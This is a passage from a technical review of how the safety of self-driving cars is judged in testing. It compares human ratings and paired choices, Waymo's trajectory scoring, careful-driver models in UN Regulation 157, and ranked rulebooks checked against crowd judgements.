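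The experiment shows that human ratings can help researchers choose what to measure, but not that the finished oracles' verdicts match people's judgements of safety, because an alarm counted as correct if the program had been altered, whether or not a rater would have objected to the drive. The raters also judged only how well a car followed an empty road, which is a small part of driving safely.

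### Choices between two drives

Scores on a scale are hard to compare, because one person's 3 may be another person's 4. Researchers can avoid this by showing raters two drives and asking which is better. The Reasonable Crowd data, used in work on ranking traffic rules, consist of such choices.

A program can turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies to driving:

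probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the two drives have equal scores, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 88% if A's score is higher by 2. The program adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. This means the choices alone cannot provide a pass mark. Raters would presumably prefer a car that narrowly missed a pedestrian to one that hit her, but that does not make the near miss acceptable. Testers who use paired choices must therefore also ask which drives people would accept.

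Some pairs of trajectories have no clear winner. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected choices between a recorded human driver's trajectory and an alternative, and discarded pairs too ambiguous to judge. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reused the 1,166 test pairs but removed another 304. In one of these, one car crept forward and the other stood still, and both were safe. Leaving out such pairs is reasonable, but it makes the test easier, so the accuracy figures do not apply to all the choices a tester might face.

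### Scores for candidate trajectories

Ratings and paired choices both require people to look at the drives being tested. Waymo's researchers wanted to reuse old judgements to score new driving programs. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) published 4,021 recorded 20-second scenes, chosen for rare events such as a flock of birds in the road or a falling scooter. They estimate that such scenes make up less than 0.03% of driving.

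A rater first finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. Software proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The rater picks three, including at least one good one, and scores them. Each starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The rater may deduct more if a trajectory has several faults.

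Legality is therefore only one of five criteria. A trajectory whose only fault was breaking a law would lose 2 points and score 8, well above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe driving. This fits the view that breaking a law can be acceptable. But the standard deduction for a safety fault is also 2, so a trajectory with only that fault would score 8 as well, which is hard to defend in a safety test.

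To score a new program, Waymo compares its planned trajectory with the three that the rater scored. It does this at two points, three and five seconds into the plan. At each point, the score from one of the rater's trajectories is:

score = rater's score × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

To find *d*, the scoring program divides the sideways gap between the two trajectories by an allowed sideways gap, does the same for the gap along the road, and takes the larger result. At speeds of at least 11 metres per second, the allowed gaps are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. They are half as large at very low speeds. A plan within both limits gets the rater's full score, but the score falls quickly outside them. The program takes the best score from the three trajectories at three seconds and again at five, averages the two scores, and raises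 any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose a fast-moving car's plan is closest to a trajectory that the rater gave 10. After three seconds the plan is 1.5 metres to one side of it, so *d* is 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. After five seconds the plan is still 1.5 metres to one side, which is now within the allowance, so the score is 10. If neither of the other trajectories gives a better score, the final score is the average of the two, about 6.6.

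Plans that differ in important ways can all get the minimum score of 4. A plan gets 4 if it turns right when all three of the rater's trajectories turn left, if it follows a trajectory the rater gave 2, or if it is a sensible manoeuvre that differs greatly from all three. The score measures how close a plan is to driving that someone approved of, so it measures safety only indirectly.

Six programs from outside teams, each with a published description, scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The highest scorer, Poutine, had trained with this score as its reward. Ranking the programs by average distance from the recorded driver's path gave a different order. WayNet, for example, was among the closest to the recorded paths but scored lower than most others. This supports the idea that there is more than one good way to drive through a scene. In Waymo's own tests, the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as the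 researchers gave a program more relevant training data, more cameras and more computation. That is encouraging, but in a direct test, raters would judge the programs' own plans.

Song and colleagues criticise the method because human ratings are expensive and nobody outside Waymo could tell what separated a 7 from an 8. Xu and colleagues' published list of deductions partly addresses the second complaint, but raters can still make extra deductions at their discretion.

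### Takeovers by safety drivers

A person supervising a self-driving car also makes a judgement by taking control. Unlike someone watching a video, they are in the car and have to act in time. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 recordings of takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after.

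A takeover does not always mean danger. In the original logs, 36% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, 34% concerned lane changes and 22% concerned obstacles. Drivers also sometimes intervene too late or when the car's plan was reasonable. Once they take over, nobody can observe what the car would have done. The absence of a takeover is also weak evidence of safety, since the driver may not have noticed a hazard.

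For these reasons, Ren and colleagues generated alternatives to each recorded trajectory rather than simply training the car to copy it. The alternatives included the driver's correction, moved earlier in half-second steps. They were ranked by a scorer trained on ordinary driving and on the takeovers, with a penalty for the trajectories that led up to the takeovers. When an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded trajectory, the driving program trained on the alternative. In reconstructions of real scenes, the program's success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, compared with 75.3% when it copied the recordings. Takeovers evidently contain useful judgements, but training on them worked better when the researchers allowed for the drivers' mistakes.

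### Extending judgements to more drives

Supporters of human judgement answer the objection about cost and scale by proposing to train a program on a small set of human verdicts and have it judge the remaining drives.

In *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing*, Chia, Kang and Timperley (2025) propose a method that needs few human verdicts. A program first groups simulated drives by similarity and infers a rough oracle, which can be a set of temporal-logic formulas. It then asks people only about drives that are hard to classify, such as those very close to a limit. The program uses their answers to change a threshold or add a rule, can generate more scenarios of the kind they mentioned, and then repeats the cycle. In the paper's example, a person says that a delivery drone should never exceed 15 km/h, and the program adds that limit to the oracle.

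The proposal combines human judgement with rules that people can inspect, but Chia and colleagues have not yet reported any results or said what the program should do when two people disagree. An oracle can also give a wrong verdict with high confidence. One that knew only the speed limit would have confidently passed the Santa Monica drive, so it would not have referred it to a person. Chia and colleagues also suggest asking people about drives that look unlike the others, but this would help only if the recorded data included whatever made the drive unusual.

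Song and colleagues trained a model to choose between two trajectories using camera images and a map. It agreed with the human choice on 76.0% of test pairs, compared with 41.4% for EPDMS, a common score that combines rule checks such as collisions, lane keeping and progress. The researchers had selected pairs they expected EPDMS to misjudge, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary driving. Always choosing the recorded human driver's trajectory would have matched the human choice on 78% of pairs, although the model's input did not identify that trajectory. Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed the model's choice in about 18% of cases.

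Sun, Xie and colleagues used many more human verdicts. Annotators watched 10,732 clips of human driving, said whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances, and gave a short reason. The researchers divided these clips into 33,577 two-second samples. Their model selects the rules relevant to a scene, perhaps leaving out lane keeping when a car moves around roadworks, and ordinary programs then apply those rules. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable sample at random, the larger version of the model scores the reasonable one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. In these clips, too, the human drivers had scored badly on the rules.

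The rule checks contributed to this result. The smaller version of the model reached 78%, but only 69% when the researchers trained it to score drives directly from the images. People's verdicts helped the model learn when a rule mattered, while the rule checks measured distances and positions more accurately than the model could.

A learned scorer can extend human judgement only if its training labels reflect it. The labels in *DriveReward* (2026) come from rules and a large AI model, and include a score of 0 for running a red light and 0.5 for crossing a solid line. A scorer trained on such labels is easy to produce, but it is likely to score a justified line crossing as the rule-writers would. Even Song and colleagues used human choices only for their test pairs. For training, they assumed that the recorded driver was right in 2,626 pairs and had GPT-5 label the other 1,938. GPT-5 had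 agreed with the human verdict on 82% of the test pairs of this second kind.

The reply to the cost objection also depends on raters being consistent enough for a program to learn from them, and on new drives resembling the ones they judged. Reed and colleagues doubted in 2021 that AI could apply human values to new situations. In the later results, a model predicted many human verdicts on unseen drives, but those drives came from the same collections as the training examples. Such a model could do well on roadworks and parked lorries and still fail on a hazard that no rater had considered.

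It also matters whose verdicts the scorer learns to predict. In Song and colleagues' study, one of the researchers, a specialist with more than five years' experience, labelled all the test pairs. A perfect score on that test would show only that the scorer agrees with one expert, not that the public considers the driving acceptable.

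## The case for comparison with a careful driver

Under a careful-driver standard, a car drove unsafely if an attentive, competent human in its place would have avoided a crash or made it less severe, even if the car broke no rule. If that driver could have done no better, the car meets the standard, even if it crossed a lane line or hit something. On this view, the Waymo car in Austin was right to leave its lane if the next lane was clear, because a careful driver would also have swerved around the fallen scooter rider.

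The standard also addresses both complaints about collision checks. A car fails if it runs a red light at an empty junction, because a careful driver would have stopped. It still passes if it hits a vehicle that cut in too late for anyone to brake, which is what Li and colleagues wanted.

### Duty of care

The comparison with a careful driver comes from the law of negligence. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care, and they breach it when they drive less carefully than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances. Anyone injured as a result can claim damages. The driver's own ability makes no difference. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. Breaking a traffic rule can be evidence of negligence, but drivers can be negligent while obeying every rule.

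The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen want what they call a "computer driver" to have the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. Under product liability law, an injured person may have to prove that the software was defective, which takes expensive experts and access to the manufacturer's records. In a negligence claim, they would only have to show that the car drove in a way that would be negligent for a human. The duty also applies to each drive separately. A fleet could crash less often than human drivers and still include a car that hit somebody any attentive driver would have seen. On their argument, the manufacturer should not escape liability for that crash because of the fleet's safety record, just as a human driver can't escape it by pointing to thirty years without a crash.

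The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act treats obeying the law as a separate requirement.

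International rules now contain the same comparison. UN News (2026) reported in June that a new UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The regulation does not settle how to measure that performance. Proposed text for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the careful driver as a "general concept" and does not rank any one method above the others. Manufacturers would have to explain how they had applied the concept.

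"Careful" and "competent" are separate requirements, and a driver can meet one without the other. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as being able to handle a critical situation. A driver who is too careful holds up traffic.

### The model in UN Regulation 157

A court can hear evidence about a single crash and decide what a careful driver would have done, but testers with thousands of simulated drives need a way to calculate it. The best-known calculations are two models of a competent and careful driver, which UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, sets out in an annex to UN Regulation 157. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Both models apply when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, or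 when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals something slower ahead of it.

For a cut-in, the first model works as follows:

1. **Recognising the hazard.** Vehicles normally wander a little within their lanes. The modelled driver ignores this until the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. **Judging the risk.** The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the movement. It counts as dangerous only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
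3. **Reacting.** Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down. This covers the time a person needs to move a foot from one pedal to the other.
4. **Braking.** The braking force builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The modelled driver never steers around the hazard.
5. **Comparing.** If the modelled driver avoids the collision, it was preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too. If not, the collision was unpreventable.

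Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when a vehicle in the next lane, travelling at 20 metres per second, starts to move into the car's lane. The gap between them is 9 metres when the other vehicle leaves its normal zone. The car is closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.8 seconds, which is short enough to count as dangerous.

| Time since the vehicle left its zone | Modelled driver | Gap | Closing speed |
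|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Notices the movement | 9.0 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 0.4 s | Decides to brake | 7.0 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 1.15 s | Starts to brake | 3.25 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 1.75 s | Reaches full braking | 0.7 m | 2.7 m/s |
| 2.1 s | Has matched the other vehicle's speed | 0.2 m | 0 m/s |

The modelled driver avoids the collision by 20 centimetres, so a tested car that hit the other vehicle would fail. If the initial gap were 8 metres, the modelled driver would hit the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 3.4 metres per second, and a tested car that did the same would pass.

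The comparison sets a minimum that a car can meet without using all the advantages of its hardware. The regulation acknowledges that automated systems may prevent some collisions that a human could not, but the comparison does not require them to. It can therefore excuse a computer because a person would have reacted too slowly, which may seem odd. In Maierhofer and colleagues' distance rule, the car reacts in 0.3 seconds. A car that reacted that quickly here, and then braked like the modelled driver, would avoid the collision from 8 metres with about 3.5 metres to spare.

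The regulation's second model produces a different result in the same case. Its driver anticipates collisions by projecting both vehicles' paths forward, and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at up to 4 m/s² and in an emergency at up to 6 m/s². This driver does not wait for the other vehicle to leave a zone, so if that vehicle moves sideways from the middle of its lane at 1 metre per second, it starts braking almost 0.8 seconds before the first model's driver. From the 8-metre gap, even gentle braking avoids the collision by about 2 metres.

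The same crash is therefore unpreventable under one model and preventable under the other, and the regulation's only direction is that "guidance can be taken" from the two. A careful-driver model, like an encoded rule, replaces the law's vague words with exact numbers. These numbers are easier to check against real people because they describe a driver rather than a gap between vehicles, but someone still has to choose them.

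### Avoidable collisions as a test oracle

Tran, Riviere and colleagues, in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned a model of this kind into a test oracle. They took its numbers from the Japanese car industry's safety guidelines, and these are almost the same as the first UN model's. The tested car fails if it has a collision that the modelled driver would have avoided by braking. An earlier definition counted a collision as avoidable if the same software could have prevented it with different settings. Tran and colleagues rejected this definition because it would count a collision as unavoidable if it was caused by a software fault that no setting could fix.

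The researchers studied two situations with oncoming traffic. In one, an oncoming vehicle makes a U-turn across the car's side of the road. In the other, it swerves into the car's lane to get around an obstacle and then returns. For each combination of speeds, they calculated the distance at which a collision becomes avoidable. For example, if the car is travelling at 20 km/h in the second lane from the centre and the other vehicle starts a U-turn at 10 km/h, a collision is unavoidable from 15 metres away but avoidable from 16.

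The researchers then chose tests just on the avoidable side of this boundary and ran each test three times. They tested a February 2025 version of Autoware and six learning-based agents, which are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into driving. The table gives the number of collisions when the car's target speed was 14 km/h, the only speed at which they tested all seven systems.

| System | Collisions in 12 U-turn runs | Collisions in 18 swerve runs |
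|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 0 | 5 |
| LAV | 6 | 0 |
| TransFuser | 1 | 18 |
| InterFuser | 6 | 17 |
| Latent TransFuser | 6 | 18 |
| Late Fusion | 6 | 18 |
| Geometric Fusion | 6 | 18 |

The six agents collided in 120 of their 180 runs. Autoware did better at this speed, but it collided in 48 of another 114 runs at 20 to 40 km/h. Its recordings suggest that it collided because it mispredicted where other vehicles would go. In one U-turn crash, 1.7 seconds before the impact, the software still predicted that the other vehicle would drive diagonally across the lanes and off the road. It did not correct the prediction until a second later.

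An ordinary collision check would have recorded the same crashes, but the model also lets the researchers say that the systems had a fair chance to avoid them. At least one run of every scenario ended without a collision, which supports this claim. When the researchers added a program to Autoware that brakes hard whenever the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, it collided in only 3 of 102 runs, so simple braking was usually enough.

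The results are weaker evidence of which system is safest, because Autoware and the agents ran in different simulators, and the agents are research programs, most of them published in or before 2022. The oracle also passes any drive that ends without contact, even one that a passenger would hardly call careful. Autoware, travelling at 30 km/h, avoided hitting a vehicle that swerved at 10 km/h in all nine runs, but the time to collision fell below 0.2 seconds in every run and to 0.01 seconds in one.

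### The Santa Monica collision

Waymo publicly used the same kind of comparison to defend one of its cars in January 2026, after the car hit the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. The company said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at a higher speed.

Waymo's researchers have published a model of such a driver, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis on how to set safety standards for automated cars, explains that, unlike in the UN models, the reaction time starts when something happens that the driver did not expect, so it depends on the context and the driver's experience rather than on a fixed distance from the lane centre. The modelled driver is always looking at the threat, which makes NIEON a more demanding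 standard than an average driver, who sometimes looks away.

The main objection to Waymo's defence is that the comparison begins too late. If the modelled driver takes over when the child appears, that driver is already travelling at the car's 17 mph. The comparison can then show that the car reacted well, but not whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

The speed at which the comparison starts can change its result. A driver with the reactions and brakes assumed in the first UN model, which was not designed for pedestrians, needs 14.7 metres to stop from 17 mph and 7.7 metres from 10 mph. If a child ran out 10 metres ahead, a driver travelling at 17 mph would hit her at more than 16 mph, while one travelling at 10 mph would stop over 2 metres short of her. A comparison that started at 17 mph would classify the collision as unpreventable.

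Olleja distinguishes crash avoidance, an immediate response to a vehicle or person on a collision course, from conflict avoidance, acting early enough to prevent such a situation. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) write that most virtual tests concentrate on crash avoidance. They propose a framework that would also judge driving more broadly, both in individual scenarios and over many drives.

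Defenders of the careful-driver standard can reply that the fault is in the calculation, not the standard. In a negligence case, a court can consider the driver's speed before the child appeared as well as their reaction afterwards. Testers could do the same by asking first how fast a careful driver would have approached and then how that driver would have responded. Regulation 157 defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall risk compared with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", and overall risk includes the risk from approaching too fast.

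This reply is right about the standard, but it makes the calculation much harder. Olleja points out that if a model takes over from the original driver too early, the simulated event may no longer resemble the real one. A car with adaptive cruise control, for example, might have started slowing long before the last five seconds that crash databases typically record, and so never have reached the recorded situation. In the Santa Monica case, a more cautious driver might have reached that point in the road a few seconds later, after the girl had crossed. The comparison would then be a poor measure of driving quality, because a reckless driver who arrived a few seconds earlier would also have missed her.

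A better method is to estimate how often different approach speeds would lead to a serious injury across many cases in which a child steps out earlier or later. But testers would then need to know how likely a child is to run out and how much delay to other traffic is acceptable. The reaction times in Regulation 157 don't provide either of these. Waymo's comparison is therefore useful evidence that the car responded well once it could see the girl, but weak evidence that the drive as a whole was careful.

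### Whether the models drive like careful people

A careful-driver model also has to behave like a careful driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both UN models on 38 real near-crashes from the United States in which a vehicle cut in and the driver behind braked in time. They reconstructed the events from video and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

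| | First UN model | Second UN model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without crashing | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

On average, the first model reacted about half a second later than the real drivers, and it crashed in three cases where they had avoided a crash. The drivers were volunteers in a study of everyday driving and were not selected for their skill. A model meant to represent a careful driver should at least match them.

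The second model avoided every crash but braked on average about 0.7 seconds earlier than the drivers, sometimes before the other vehicle had moved far enough sideways for a person to see it as a threat. In earlier tests on recorded German motorway traffic, it had often reacted to vehicles that were not changing lanes. With the first model as an oracle, a car could pass despite a crash that ordinary people avoid, while with the second it could fail for a crash that no human would have anticipated.

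The sample somewhat favours the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that somebody avoided. This probably explains little of the first model's poor result, since only 3 of the 685 cut-ins the researchers started with were crashes. It matters more that the researchers left out distracted drivers and those who had steered to safety, and that the 38 events do not test the models in the other two situations the regulation covers.

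Olleja thinks both models handle urgency and surprise badly. The first doesn't account for the other vehicle's sideways speed, so it treats a sudden swerve and a slow drift the same once the vehicle has left its zone. The second starts to brake for any predicted collision, however distant. NIEON handles surprise but, in Olleja's assessment, not urgency.

Newer models come closer to real behaviour. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, describes a simulated driver who can both brake and steer. The simulated driver expects other people to follow traffic rules. When another vehicle does something unexpected, evidence builds up that the driver's current plan is no longer suitable, and once that evidence passes a threshold, the driver looks for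 a new plan. The model also includes physical limits, such as the 0.2 seconds it takes to move a foot between pedals.

The researchers fitted the model to human data on two situations, a vehicle ahead that brakes and an oncoming vehicle that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it, unchanged, on a third, in which a vehicle turns into the driver's path at a junction. The model closely reproduced when people responded, whether they braked or steered, and how they carried out the manoeuvre. This is a harder test than the UN models have passed, and it suggests that one model could eventually cover many kinds of conflict.

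A model that fits human behaviour well will also reproduce human mistakes. Schumann and colleagues' model sometimes crashes because people in the experiments did. Using it as a standard would require deciding which of those people were careful enough. Olleja discusses a similar choice about where drivers look. A modelled driver could copy the most attentive people in the data, or look away from the road only for safety reasons, such as to check a mirror. Each choice would change which crashes count as preventable, and would require a judgement about how carefully people should drive that cannot be derived from data on their driving.

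## The case for ranking the rules

Supporters of a ranking think a car that cannot obey every encoded rule at once should break the least important one. If the rule against hitting people ranks above the rule about lanes, the Waymo car in Austin was right to swerve, provided it put nobody else in danger.

A programmer could get the same verdict by writing an exception into the lane rule, but would then have to write one for every other possible conflict. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe listing all the combinations as cumbersome and often intractable. With a ranking, the programmer decides only once which of two rules gives way, and that decision also applies in situations nobody foresaw.

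Another way to handle conflicts is to give each rule a weight and add up the weighted violations. But enough small violations can then outweigh a large one. If a collision adds 10 penalty points and each second outside the lane adds 1, a car that spends 11 seconds outside its lane to avoid hitting somebody gets a worse score than a car that stays in its lane and hits them. Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario, so weights that work on one road may fail on another.

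Some scores use two levels to avoid this. EPDMS, the combined score that did poorly against human choices in the tests by Song and colleagues, is one of them. *Driving on Registers* (2026), a paper on driving software, gives its general form:

score = (results for basic rules, multiplied together) × (weighted average of the other results)

The basic rules include avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable part of the road. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so a smooth ride cannot make up for a crash. But a car that mounts an empty pavement to avoid a child can get the same zero as a car that hits the child, whereas a full ranking of the rules would distinguish between them.

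### How a rulebook compares two drives

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the rulebook in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), while working on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority among them.

Each rule gives a drive a violation score, which is 0 if the drive complies and rises with the seriousness of the breach. The score can come from temporal logic or any other measure. For a 45 km/h speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the greatest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a slower impact gets a lower score than a faster one.

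The order can be partial, so some pairs of rules may have no ranking between them. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, B breaks a more important rule more badly than A. Usually a tester needs only the most important rule that each drive breaks. The drive whose most important broken rule ranks lower is better. If that rule is the same for both, the drive that breaks it less is better.

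In one of the paper's examples, a car comes to an obstacle and has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| D | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule about length ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with no ranking between them. Trajectory A is the worst because it is the only one blocked. C is better than D because they break the same rules and C is shorter. But this ordering doesn't settle whether B, which squeezes past the obstacle, is better than C, which leaves the lane. B is the best of the four if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and C is the best if clearance ranks higher.

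Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because a regulator can set the priorities that matter and leave the rest to developers. The gaps are a drawback in a test oracle, since a tester who has to choose between B and C gets no answer.

The gaps also let countries share a basic rulebook and add their own priorities. The researchers prove that a country can rank two unranked rules, merge two rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any earlier verdict that one drive was better than another. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse earlier verdicts, so a country that added an important one would have to recheck its old test results.

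The order of the rules also determines what counts as unsafe. In another example, a car cannot stop in time and must either hit an obstacle in its lane or cross into the path of an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues replace the single collision rule with two, one for crashes that are the car's fault and a lower-ranked one for crashes that others cause. Under this order, the car should hit the obstacle. Taken literally, the order would also require a car to accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a minor one that was its own. With a single collision rule based on impact energy, the lighter crash would be better no matter who was to blame.

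### The error value

Comparing drives in pairs does not give each drive a score of its own. Chang and colleagues use an error value for this purpose. It is the sum of the weights of all the rules that a drive breaks, where:

weight of a rule = 2^(number of rules that rank below it)

Their example has four rules. The rule against collisions has three rules below it, so its weight is 2³, or 8. The second rule has two below it and a weight of 4. The last two, one of which concerns clearance on the right, have none below them and a weight of 1 each. A drive with a collision and too little clearance on the right has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9, out of a possible 14.

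The powers of two prevent lower rules from outweighing a higher one. A drive that breaks every rule except the one against collisions scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is better than the 8 for a collision alone.

The error value can distinguish driving programs that would score about the same on a plain rule check. Chang and colleagues rebuilt near-accidents from Californian crash reports in a simulator and searched for conditions in which two programs failed. In the scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple program that followed a set path broke at least one rule in 99.3% of runs, and a program trained by trial and error did so in 96.5%. Their average error values were 0.47 and 0.25, on a scale where 1 means a drive broke every rule.

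The error value records only whether a drive broke a rule. Hitting a pedestrian at walking pace raises it as much as hitting one at 50 km/h, although the two collisions would get very different violation scores in a direct comparison.

### A test against human choices

A ranking is a good test oracle only if its order is right. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with people's choices between drives. Most of the researchers worked at Motional, a self-driving car company.

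The researchers created 92 simulated scenarios and 576 drives through them, choosing cases where rules conflicted. They recruited 65 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each rater had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. The raters watched two drives through the same scenario and chose the one with more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, an average of 24 per pair.

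Experts wrote 14 rules and ranked them without seeing the raters' choices:

| Priority | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Do not hit pedestrians or other vulnerable road users |
| 2 | Do not hit vehicles |
| 3 | Stay on the drivable part of the road |
| 4 | Keep clear of pedestrians off the road; keep clear of pedestrians on the road |
| 5 | Slow down enough to acknowledge a person in the car's path |
| 6 | Give way to vehicles with the right of way |
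| 7 | Drive on the correct side of the road |
| 8 | Keep clear of parked cars |
| 9 | Keep clear of vehicles on the right; keep clear of vehicles on the left |
| 10 | Keep clear of the vehicle ahead; obey the speed limit; stay in the lane |

The two rules at level 4 are not ranked against each other, and neither are the two at level 9. At level 10, clearance ahead is not ranked against the other two rules.

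About 96% of the drives broke at least one rule, and the average drive broke four. A plain rule check would therefore have flagged nearly all of them and been no help in choosing between them. The researchers designed the scenarios to force trade-offs, so these figures don't measure how often cars break rules in ordinary traffic.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to combine the raters' choices into one score per drive, and counted the drive with the higher score as the crowd's choice. The rulebook did not rank either drive above the other in 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because the most important rule broken was left clearance in one drive and right clearance in the other. On the remaining 1,564 pairs, the rulebook matched the crowd's choice 78.9% of the time. The median rater matched the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time.

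Guessing would match about half of the crowd's choices. Kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for guessing, is about 0.58 for the rulebook and about 0.68 for the median rater. The comparison slightly favours the raters because their own votes helped determine the crowd's choice.

Helou and colleagues also trained several machine-learning models on the choices, using the same 14 violation scores. The best, a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined), reached 82.3%, and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the scores, reached 79.1%. For a fair comparison, the researchers used a small decision tree to decide the cases that the rulebook could not, and this combination reached 78.4%. It did almost as well as logistic regression, even though the rulebook was written without any of the data.

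One pair of drives shows why supporters of the rulebook might still choose it over a slightly more accurate model. The car hit a vehicle in the first drive and a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user in the second. Of the 34 raters, 29 preferred the first drive, and the rulebook also ranked it higher, but the random forest and logistic regression both ranked the second higher. A rulebook that puts people's safety first cannot make this mistake as long as its collision check works, whereas a model that learns only from choices can, depending on its examples.

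### Where the rulebook and the crowd differed

Some of the rulebook's errors occurred because the raters were divided. The following table groups the pairs by the size of the majority and gives the accuracy of the rulebook combined with the decision tree.

| Share of raters in the majority | Pairs | Agreement with the crowd's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% |
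| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 86.8% |

A wrong verdict is weak evidence against the rulebook when raters are split almost evenly. But the rulebook was also wrong on about 13% of the pairs where more than 90% of raters agreed. Divided opinion cannot explain these roughly 100 errors, which make up a quarter of its total.

Helou and colleagues looked at individual pairs of drives to find out what had gone wrong. In one pair, a car changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians who were not on the road. The rulebook favoured this drive, but all 14 raters chose the one in which the car stayed in its lane. The researchers concluded that the required distance might be too large. In another pair, one car was much slower than the other but broke the rule on clearance from pedestrians in the road by more. The rulebook favoured the faster car, but 33 of 34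 raters chose the slower one. The required clearance already increased with speed, but evidently not by enough.

In a third pair, pedestrians were using a crosswalk, and the rulebook had no rule about giving way to them there. A ranking can justify breaking one rule only for the sake of another rule in the book. The same problem arises in the study by Song and colleagues. The recorded human drivers lost marks in EPDMS mainly for lane keeping and progress, but they had often moved over or slowed down for good reason. If that reason is not in the rulebook, ranking lane keeping lower does not help, because the drive that stays in its lane still breaks fewer rules.

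Engineers can correct a threshold or add a missing rule without giving up the ranking, but a fourth pair of drives shows a problem with strict ranking itself. In one drive, the car came much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it went slightly over onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 raters chose the second drive, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because driving on the correct side has priority over clearance. Strict priority prevents many small faults from outweighing a serious one, but it makes a trivial breach of a high rule count as worse than a large breach of a lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

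The study was also limited to sunny weather on two simulated maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. The videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit anything. This is a serious weakness because the rulebook puts collisions first, so raters who missed a collision would seem to disagree with its ranking.

### Groups of rules and different wordings

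Chang and colleagues tested a newer rulebook on the same choices in 2026. They had collected 19 rules, for which there are more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. For this test, they left out progress and passenger comfort and used five groups, from most to least important:

1. **Safety-critical rules**, which directly affect the safety of road users.
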